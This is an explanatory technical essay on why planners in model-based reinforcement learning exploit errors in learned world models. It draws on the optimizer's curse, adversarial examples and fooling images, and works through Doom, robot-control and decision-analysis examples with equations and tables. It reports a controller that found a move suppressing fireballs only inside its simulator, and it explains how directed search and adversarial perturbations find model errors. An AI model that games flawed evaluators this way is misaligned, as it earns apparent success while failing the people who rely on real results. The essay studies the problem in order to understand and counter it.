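# Why planners exploit errors in learned models: adversarial examples, the optimizer's curse and extremal Goodhart

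## How a planner uses a learned model, and what exploiting it means

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions in two stages. It first learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen when it acts, then searches those predictions for a plan that scores well. The predictor is called a learned model, or world model, and the search procedure is called a planner. The planner keeps whichever plan the model scores highest. Sometimes the score is high because the model is wrong, and the plan fails when a robot or a game-playing program carries it out. Researchers call this characteristic failure model exploitation.

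In a well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two neural networks. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. The other, which kept a running memory of what came before, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. The second network could then simulate the game without Doom itself, and they trained a small controller of 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulation, using an evolutionary algorithm that varied the parameters and favoured the versions that survived longest.

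In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements put it out. Movement has no such effect in the real game. The trick was probably easier to find because the controller's inputs included the predicting network's internal memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's variables.

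The predicting network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, which is a blend of several bell curves. The simulation draws the next frame from this distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in 100 real games. The figure after each ± is the spread across games.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
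|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

The controller trained at temperature 0.10 has the highest score inside the model but does slightly worse in Doom than random play. At so low a temperature, the simulation never jumps from the bell curve in which a monster waits to the one in which it shoots, so the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy scores close to 2,100 there, and the controller has nothing to learn from. This differs from the fireball trick because the model is wrong about every policy alike. The row at 0.50 could reflect either the fireball trick or monsters that never shoot.

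Randomness helped partly by bringing back monsters that shoot, which the low-temperature simulation had dropped. It also made the trick harder to find. A plausible reason is that putting out a fireball means steering the network's memory along a particular path, and random draws keep knocking it off that path, so a controller that relies on the trick dies in many simulated games and the evolutionary algorithm discards it. But the noise also makes simulated fireballs swerve unpredictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, which is why the scores at 1.15 and 1.30 are lower inside the model than outside it. At 1.30 the simulation is hard enough that the controller learns a more cautious and less successful way of playing. Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a setting to tune, and tuning it requires the real game, because scores inside the model fall as temperature rises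 and don't show that 1.15 is the best choice.

### States, returns and the fitting of a model

The state $s_t$ describes the system at time $t$. For a robot, it typically includes the joint angles and velocities and the positions of nearby objects. The action $a_t$ is what the controller does at that time. The dynamics $f$ map a state and an action to the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, or to a distribution over next states if the outcome is random. Each step gives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the return is the sum of these rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or a policy, which maps each state to an action.

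In most applications nobody knows $f$, so engineers fit a substitute $\hat f$ to recorded transitions. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. It adjusts a neural network's parameters $\phi$ to make the average squared error of one-step predictions over the data set $D$ as small as possible:

$$\min_\phi \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \in D} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat f_\phi(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

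To score a plan, the program applies $\hat f$ to the current state and the first action, then to the predicted state and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. The sum of the rewards along this predicted path is the plan's predicted return, $\hat J$. Its true return, $J$, is the sum of the rewards when the real system carries out the plan.

The recipe measures average error over the recorded transitions, but the planner need not stay near them. Kurutach and colleagues point out that testing a model on held-out data, a standard statistical safeguard, can show that it predicts well on more data of the same kind, but the search for a better policy moves toward regions where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate.

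*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's prediction error indicates how useful the model is for planning. The researchers tuned a planner on the true dynamics of five simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, then swapped in learned models without changing the planner's settings. Because the planner already worked with the true dynamics, any failure after the swap was mostly due to the model. On four of the bodies, the planner did nearly as well with the learned models as with the true dynamics, although in one task its plans had a ball passing through the top of a cup. On the humanoid, every learned model failed, and the planner produced plans in which the figure floated in midair. The researchers also trained models to predict longer stretches at once. Prediction error kept falling as the stretches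 grew, but in two of the tasks the planner's reward fell once the stretches became very long.

### How planners search

The simplest planner, best-of-N, draws N action sequences independently from a fixed distribution, runs each through the model and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. Its search strength, meaning how hard it optimizes, is N.

The cross-entropy method, or CEM, repeats this in rounds. It draws a batch of action sequences, keeps the best-scoring fraction (say the top tenth), refits the mean and spread of its sampling distribution to those survivors, and draws again. After a few rounds the samples crowd into a region that the model rates highly and that the original distribution might almost never have reached. Lutter and colleagues used a planner of this kind. A close relative, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), throws no sample away. It takes a weighted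 average of all of them, in which sequence $i$ has weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\hat J_i / \lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat J_j / \lambda)}$$

A small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring sequence, as in best-of-N, while a large $\lambda$ gives nearly a plain average.

Sampling planners need only the model's scores. If the model is a neural network, a planner can also compute how a small change in each action would change the predicted return, and move all the actions slightly in the direction that raises it: $a \leftarrow a + \alpha \nabla_a \hat J(a)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is gradient ascent on the predicted return, and search strength is measured by the number of steps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) is a recent planner that uses this method. A sampling planner can favor an action sequence only after happening to sample it, whereas a gradient planner computes how to improve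 the sequence it has. This difference matters when a plan consists of hundreds of numbers.

Finally, a program can train a policy inside the model, as in the Doom experiment. It searches over the policy's parameters, by evolution or by gradients, and produces a rule that covers many states. In the basic version that Kurutach and colleagues describe, training continues until the predicted return stops improving, so the same model is used both to guide the search and to judge when it has succeeded. They found that checking the policy from new starting states was not enough, because the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. Planners that search over action sequences usually have some protection from these mistakes because they use model predictive control, which means they carry out only the first action or so, observe the real state and plan again. Each new observation corrects the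 imagined state.

### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment and regret are two different measures of how badly a choice turned out. Disappointment is the predicted return of the chosen plan minus its true return. Regret is the true return of the best available plan minus the true return of the chosen one. The following example uses three invented plans and three invented models that score them.

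| | True return | Model that overrates all three | Model that underrates A and B | Model that badly overrates C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50 | 90 | 5 | 48 |
| Plan B | 45 | 80 | 8 | 44 |
| Plan C | 10 | 55 | 12 | 95 |
| Chosen plan | | A | C | C |
| Disappointment | | 40 | 2 | 85 |
| Regret | | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The model that overrates everything predicts a much higher score than the plan achieves, but this does no harm because A was the right choice anyway. The model that underrates A and B predicts C's score almost exactly, yet following it loses 40 points. Only the last model is exploited in the sense that matters here: the planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it, and that plan does worse in reality than one the model ranked lower. The model that underrates A and B does not qualify, because correcting C's score would still leave C ahead, 10 to 8.

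A line of algebra connects the two measures. Write $b$ for the best plan and $c$ for the chosen one. Then

$$J(b) - J(c) = [J(b) - \hat J(b)] + [\hat J(b) - \hat J(c)] + [\hat J(c) - J(c)]$$

The left side is regret and the last bracket is disappointment. The middle bracket is zero or negative if the planner found the plan with the highest predicted return. So regret is at most disappointment plus the amount by which the model underrates the best plan. Nobody can observe that underrating without knowing which plan is best and trying it.

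In the Doom table, the controller trained at temperature 1.30 scored 732 in the model and 753 in the game, so there was no disappointment. Yet the controller trained at 1.15 averaged 339 more steps in the game.

The same gap matters when interpreting a reassuring result from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which trained policies on very short imagined sequences that branched off from real recorded states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the paper's tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. The paper concluded from the Hopper comparison that the policy might not be exploiting the model at all. Taken alone, that comparison concerns disappointment, and it could look just as good if the model underrated a much better way of hopping. The paper's stronger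 evidence on regret is that the policies ended up about as good as those from the best methods that use no model. *Dream-MPC* similarly compares predicted and actual returns on a single task and finds only small differences.

### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Schneider described this failure before it had its name, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996). He fitted a model to 50 data points from a cart balancing a pole, then computed the best policy on the assumption that the model was correct. The policy moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed it from further out. Schneider attributed this to the best path under the model straying far from the data used to fit it. "Exploiting" in his title refers to making good use of a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, not to this failure.

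In *PILCO*, a method for learning control from very few trials, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) cite Schneider for a problem they call model bias, the assumption in most such methods that the learned model resembles the real system closely enough. They observe that away from the data, a model that commits to a single function makes essentially arbitrary predictions with full confidence. The word "bias" locates the fault in the model, but by 2018 the vocabulary had shifted toward the search. Kurutach and colleagues wrote of policies that exploit regions with too little data, and identified this with model bias, while Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of cheating the world model. In 2019 Janner and colleagues referred to "model exploitation", in quotation marks, as a problem that several recent papers had raised. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this history and finds no single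 origin for the term.

The meaning of exploitation is still not quite settled. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the search finding parts of the state space where the model is erroneously optimistic. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) similarly describes actions with highly over-optimistic imagined rewards. Both descriptions are close to disappointment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead defines exploitation as a case where the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real performance, which is closer to regret.

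There are three explanations for why planners exploit model errors. Ha and Schmidhuber combined two separate ideas in one passage when they called their fireball policy "adversarial" and also attributed such failures to states far from the training data. According to the optimizer's curse, a planner that picks the plan with the highest of many imperfect estimates will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the errors are random and average out to zero. On the adversarial-example account, the planner exploits the model's errors to find an input with a high predicted return, much as an attacker alters an image until a classifier confidently mislabels it. Extremal Goodhart is a variant of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. On this account, searching for very high predicted returns leads to plans unlike anything in the data, where predicted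 and true return are no longer correlated.

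## The optimizer's curse: selecting among noisy estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that if many analysts studied the same project, their estimates would average out to its true value. Here, "true value" means what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. The recommended project will still, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, because a project is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. In a similar effect that economists call the winner's curse, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

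For a planner, the projects are candidate plans, the estimates are predicted returns $\hat J$ and the true values are true returns $J$. As before, let $b$ be the best plan and $c$ the chosen one. Then

$$\hat J(c) - J(c) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - J(c) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - J(b)$$

The first step holds because the planner chose $c$, so $\hat J(c)$ is at least $\hat J(b)$. The second holds because no plan has a higher true return than $b$. The right-hand side averages to zero over the noise, because the estimates are unbiased and the noise doesn't affect which plan is best. The expected disappointment on the left therefore can't be negative. Unbiased estimates don't guarantee a zero average for $c$, because the noise affects which plan the planner chooses. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which gives the proof in this form, adds that any chance of picking the wrong option makes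 the expected disappointment positive.

When the estimates are unbiased, the model's error in valuing the best plan averages zero, so expected regret is at most expected disappointment.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth zero, whose estimates are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. Regret is zero in every case because no option is better than the one chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) also stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision.

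The disappointment shrinks when some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and kept the noise the same. A simulation error made the published figures for this case wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment as first published | Corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
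|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Expected disappointment can't be lower than expected regret, and checking this would have shown that 0.22 was wrong. At a separation of 1, the choice is wrong 27% of the time and each wrong choice has a regret of at least 1, so expected regret is at least 0.27.

### What stronger search does when the noise is normal

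To see whether a longer search helps, suppose the candidates' true returns vary. Let $J$ be a candidate's true return relative to the average candidate, and let it be normal with variance $\tau^2$. The model predicts $\hat J = J + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of $J$ and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. We want the expected true return of a plan given its predicted return.

Look for the number $k$ that makes $J - k\hat J$ uncorrelated with $\hat J$. The covariance of the two is $\tau^2 - k(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, which is zero when

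$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the expected value of $J - k\hat J$ is still zero once $\hat J$ is known. The expected true return given $\hat J$ is therefore $k\hat J$, the prediction shrunk by the factor $k$. The formula also holds for the chosen plan, because when the candidates are independent, the lower scores of the others give no further information about its true return.

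The other ingredient is $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ and never exceeds it. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t m_N} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max_i Z_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t Z_i}\right] \;=\; N e^{t^2/2}$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second bounds the largest term by the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $m_N \le (\ln N)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

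*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a planner with realistic values of $N$. The planner uses the cross-entropy method and draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all. For $N$ = 3, 300 and 9,000, $m_N$ is about 0.85, 2.9 and 3.8, against bounds of 1.5, 3.4 and 4.3. The table below treats the candidates as independent draws, which is accurate for best-of-N but not for the cross-entropy method, whose later rounds depend on the model's earlier scores. Both variances are 1, so $k$ is one half and predicted returns have standard deviation $\sqrt 2$.

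| Candidates | Predicted return of the chosen plan | True return | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

(Before rounding, the true return is exactly half the prediction.) Drawing thirty times as many candidates adds about a third to the disappointment, and the true return rises by the same amount. In general

$$\text{true return} = \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\, m_N, \qquad \text{disappointment} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\, m_N$$

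The predicted and true returns of the best-scoring plan both keep growing with $N$, however noisy the model is. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true returns, the best-scoring of 300 plans has a predicted return of 9.1 and a true return of 0.9. For the best-scoring of 9,000, the figures are 12.1 and 1.2. Under these assumptions, more search never hurts on average, even with a model this inaccurate. An engineer who cut the search short to avoid disappointment would, on average, get a worse plan.

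With both variances at 1, regret also grows, from 0.8 with 300 candidates to 1.1 with 9,000, because the best of 9,000 plans is better than the best of 300 and the planner captures only part of the improvement. So a rise in regret does not by itself mean that the extra search led to a worse plan.

Writers on Goodhart's law call this kind of shortfall regressional Goodhart. The reassuring part of the result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution and can fail when extreme errors are much more common.

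### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the estimates given the true values. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to compute each option's posterior mean, its expected true value given the estimates, and picks the option with the highest. In the normal case with prior mean $\mu$, the posterior mean is $\mu + k(\hat J - \mu)$.

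Choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. An unbiased estimate is right on average across repeated estimates of the same true value, but the person choosing knows only the estimates. The posterior mean is the average true value given those estimates, so using them to choose an option doesn't bias it.

If the noise is equal on every option, every option has the same $k$, so the correction pulls all the estimates toward the same mean in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The estimate for the best of the 300 plans in the table falls from 4.1 to 2.0, but it is still the same plan. The correction therefore reduces disappointment to zero without changing regret. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, likewise separates the bias in a winner's estimate from regret and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker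 cares about.

Unequal noise can change the choice. Suppose two plans both have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1.

| | Predicted return | Noise variance | $k$ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plan B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A planner that ranks options by raw predictions picks A and gives up a full point on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that in general, with a correct prior, ranking by posterior means yields at least as much on average as ranking by raw estimates, and more if the two sometimes disagree.

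Planners usually face unequal noise, because a learned model tends to predict better where it had plenty of data. Unequal noise also weakens the claim that more search never hurts. Suppose that 99% of candidate plans have a noise variance of 0.25 and the other 1% have a noise variance of 99, with no bias in any prediction and a true variance of 1 throughout. The plan with the highest predicted return among 10 candidates has an expected true return of about 1.3, because most batches of 10 contain no very noisy plan. With 300 candidates, the expected true return drops to about 0.9. With 9,000, one of the roughly 90 very noisy plans almost always wins, and the expected true return falls to about 0.25. Ranking plans by their posterior means would prevent this decline, because the chosen plan's expected true return would then equal the expected maximum of the posterior means, and adding independent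 candidates can't lower that maximum.

The correction requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts for language models, applies a similar correction using each candidate prompt's measured improvement and standard error, shrinking the noisiest improvements most. A planner's predicted returns come without standard errors. Choosing a prior is also difficult. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary distributions would come from. A very flat prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, so the disappointment returns unless the true values really are as spread out as the prior implies. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior when the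 same data are used both to select an option and to evaluate it.

### Whether a planner meets the assumptions

Once training ends, a deterministic model's error on a given plan is fixed, so scoring the plan again gives the same error. To treat errors as noise that averages to zero, one has to specify what varies.

It could be the training data. Imagine collecting a fresh data set of the same kind many times and fitting a new model to each. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) takes its averages in this way for decisions that do best on a sample. If every fixed decision has an unbiased estimate, Jensen's inequality gives

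$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat J(a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(a)\right] = \max_a J(a)$$

so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the true return of the best decision available. A sample average is unbiased for a fixed decision, but a return computed through a learned model generally isn't, even if the model's predictions of the next state are. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance between a robot's gripper and a target, and the predicted position is unbiased with error variance $s^2$ in one dimension. The predicted reward is then too low by $s^2$ on average. With a reward that curves the other way it would be too high. Besides, an average over imagined data sets describes a population of models, and the robot runs only one of them.

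The variation could also come from the network's random starting weights. Training several networks on the same data from different starting weights shows how much their predictions differ. But a mistake caused by a gap in the data can appear in all of them, and averaging their predictions won't remove it.

For a single trained model, the natural source of randomness is the draw of candidate plans. In best-of-N, each draw gives a plan's true return and its predicted return, and these pairs are independent across draws. The normal calculation then applies if the pairs are jointly normal and the errors average zero and are unrelated to true return, but training does not guarantee these conditions. The best of 9,000 candidates also comes from roughly the top 0.01% of the model's scores, where errors may be very different from those on a typical candidate.

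#### Correlated errors

Smith and Winkler also considered estimates that share a source of error, as when several plans for developing an oil field rely on one guess about how much oil is there. In their example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero.

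The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the planner picks the best of 300 plans and both variances are 1. If 90% of the noise variance comes from an error common to all the plans, expected disappointment falls from 2.0 to about 0.3, and expected true return rises from 2.0 to 2.7. The common error shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it can't influence the choice.

A planner's errors are probably shared less evenly. Plans that pass through similar states tend to share errors, while plans that go elsewhere may not. Nine thousand similar plans therefore give far fewer than 9,000 separate chances of a lucky error, and a calculation that assumes independent errors exaggerates the curse. But if the model overrates one plan, it probably overrates the neighbouring plans too, so scoring small variations of the winner gives false reassurance. Errors that vary smoothly from plan to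 plan also let an adaptive search move step by step towards plans the model overrates more, which it could not do if the errors were independent.

#### Errors that are biased before any selection

One safeguard is to choose with one model and evaluate the winner with another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this works if the two estimates are independent and the second is unbiased. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning applies the same idea to reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly updates it with the highest estimate for the next state, which tends to be too high. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

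A second model doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 evaluated the decision with the same kind of model, including 35 that used the same model. The researchers then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of the real problem.

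They also built small examples to show how this can happen with accurate models and split samples. In one, nearly all past refugees went to the same city, and employment depended on a personal trait but not on the city. It's impossible to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in that city. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two possibilities. The fitted model therefore shows a false benefit from matching people to cities. With enough data, any model fitted the same way to a fresh sample shows nearly the same false benefit.

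Another of their examples has no noise. An outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to a peak, then drops to 0 at dose 1. Suppose the peak has height 1 and is at dose 0.99, and an analyst with unlimited data spread evenly over all doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line has slope 0.995 and a mean squared error of only about 0.003, but it keeps rising after the true outcome starts to drop. The model therefore predicts the highest outcome, 0.995, at dose 1, where the true outcome is 0.

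Suppose a planner searches this model by drawing doses at random and keeping the one with the highest predicted outcome. The true outcome of the chosen dose averages 0.87 when the planner draws 10 doses, 0.32 when it draws 300 and 0.01 when it draws 9,000, while the predicted outcome rises from 0.90 toward 0.995. Bastani and colleagues call this a winner's curse, but Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't cover it because the model's estimates are biased. The model was already wrong about dose 1 before the search, and refitting it to new data would reproduce the error exactly.

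## Adversarial examples: searching along the model's errors

In the dose example, the planner draws doses at random and reaches the model's mistake only by chance. Gradient planners and the cross-entropy method use the scores of earlier candidates to choose new ones, so they can move toward a mistake. Research on image classifiers shows how much more error a directed search can find than a random one.

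Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term adversarial example for an image that a neural network misclassifies because of a tiny, deliberately chosen change. For an image $x$, a network $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

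The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in the allowed range. They could only approximate the smallest change, but for every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. Random changes are far less effective. On one network that recognized handwritten digits, chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

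### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, scattered as densely among ordinary images as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ input numbers, and an attacker may change each number by at most $\epsilon$. The best attack raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the output rises by

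$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

A random change that adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ at each input has no effect on average. If the weights are equal in magnitude, the typical size of its effect is $\epsilon m \sqrt n$, because most of the contributions cancel. For the 784 pixels of a small digit image, the coordinated change has 28 times the effect of a typical random one, although both change each pixel by the same amount.

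Many standard components of neural networks are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using an attack that computes the gradient of the network's loss once and changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The errors persisted over a wide range of movement in the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones.

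*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. It reports that an adversarial image appears to lie many linear pieces away from the original, and that networks change slope more often along the attack direction than along random ones. These findings are evidence against treating the network as one linear function near each image. But a function can change slope many times and still rise, and small effects can add up along the way.

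### Fooling images and plans

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs slightly from a real one. A planner usually has no real plan to alter, so a closer parallel is the fooling image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made fooling images by starting from random pixels and using an evolutionary algorithm to raise the network's score for a chosen class. Within 50 generations, every run produced images that people could not recognize as digits but that a digit-recognizing network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Like a sampling planner, the algorithm used only the network's scores. Gradient ascent also produced fooling images.

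The search was harder on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations of mutating pixels directly, the median confidence was about 22%. The researchers then evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, and the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. The search therefore exploited the network much better when it varied formulas instead of pixels. Some of the patterns contained a fragment that distinguishes a class from the others, such as a baseball's red stitching on a white background, without showing the object itself.

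Like this algorithm, a planner typically starts from random candidates, can move any distance from them within the allowed range, and keeps whatever scores best. But not all of the effect comes from the search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit-recognizing network 10,000 images of random noise, and for 98% of them it assigned some digit a probability above one half. Fooling images can therefore result from both a search along the model's errors and input unlike anything in the training data.

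Tian and colleagues compare a planner's actions to the image given to a classifier, the planner's goal to the class, and the planner's predicted cost to the classifier's score. The comparison fails in three ways.

The planner's failure comes from its own search for a high predicted return, not from an attacker, and its operator wants the plan to work. It therefore differs from "adversarial Goodhart", in which another agent manipulates a measure for its own ends. By contrast, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the model's weights and slightly alters the camera image, so that the model encodes it as a different state and the planner plans from the wrong state.

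The planner can also move any distance from its starting plan, as long as it stays within the robot's range of actions, if the engineers enforce one. This gives it more room than an attacker who has to keep an image looking the same.

The most important difference is that a planner's changes alter what the robot will actually do, and many of them are real improvements. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the attack, so any rise in the score for "cat" is error. A higher predicted return, however, is some mixture of improvement and error, in proportions we can't determine from the comparison with images.

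### Thirty rounds of 300 are not 9,000 draws

An example with invented numbers shows how large an error a directed search can find. A plan consists of 50 numbers, such as two motor commands at each of 25 time steps. The planner first draws each number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's error, its predicted return minus the true return, is the sum of the 50 numbers divided by $\sqrt{50}$, so it also has a standard deviation of 1 across random plans. Suppose for now that every plan has the same true return, so the planner selects only on error.

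Best-of-N with 9,000 candidates picks a plan with an error of about 3.8 standard deviations, as in the optimizer's curse. The cross-entropy method can spend the same budget on 30 rounds of 300 candidates, keeping the top 10% each time. The average of the top tenth of a normal distribution is

$$\frac{\varphi(1.28)}{0.1} = \frac{0.1755}{0.1} = 1.755$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and 1.28 is the cutoff for the top tenth. The center of the search therefore moves up the error by 1.755 standard deviations in the first round.

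How far it moves after that depends on how quickly the spread shrinks. The survivors all have similarly large errors, so the variance of the error among them is only 0.169 of what it was. But the planner refits each of the 50 numbers separately. Each number contributes only a fiftieth of the error's variance, so its own variance falls by just $0.831/50$, or 1.7%. In the next round, the planner again draws the numbers independently, and the spread of the error is back to 0.9917 of its original size. The center moves by 1.755 of these slightly smaller standard deviations, and so on. After 30 rounds it has moved

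$$1.755 \times \sum_{t=0}^{29} 0.9917^{\,t} \;\approx\; 1.755 \times 26.6 \;\approx\; 47$$

initial standard deviations. By the bound $m_N \le \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, best-of-N would need more than $10^{470}$ candidates to match this.

| Rounds of 300 | Total candidates | Error reached by the cross-entropy method | Error reached by best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 9,000 | 47 | 3.8 |
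| 60 | 18,000 | 83 | 4.0 |

The cross-entropy method moves its sampling distribution, so an error that was extremely rare in the first round is typical later on. The total number of candidates therefore can't be used as N in the formulas for the optimizer's curse.

The calculation assumes that the error is linear everywhere, that actions have no limits and that the samples are large enough for the survivors to match the theoretical averages. With only 30 survivors per round, sampling error would usually lower the figure somewhat. Limits on the actions matter more, because by the end each number in the plan averages 6.6 initial standard deviations, and many robots could not carry out such a plan. If no number could exceed 2, the error could not exceed $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.

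Refitting each number separately also lets the search go on for longer. With unlimited samples, a planner that fitted the correlations between the 50 numbers as well would keep the reduced spread along the error, so each step would be only 0.41 times as long as the one before. The search would stall at about 3.0 standard deviations, less than best-of-N reaches. Engineers often refit each number separately because 30 survivors are far too few to estimate 1,225 correlations.

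#### When true return also varies

Now suppose that the true return rises with the first 25 numbers of the plan, and the model's error rises equally strongly with the other 25. The predicted return is their sum, so it again rises equally with all 50. After 30 rounds, the search has raised the predicted return by 47 standard deviations, and the true return and the error by 33 standard deviations each. The true return falls far short of the prediction, but it keeps rising, as it does when the noise is normal.

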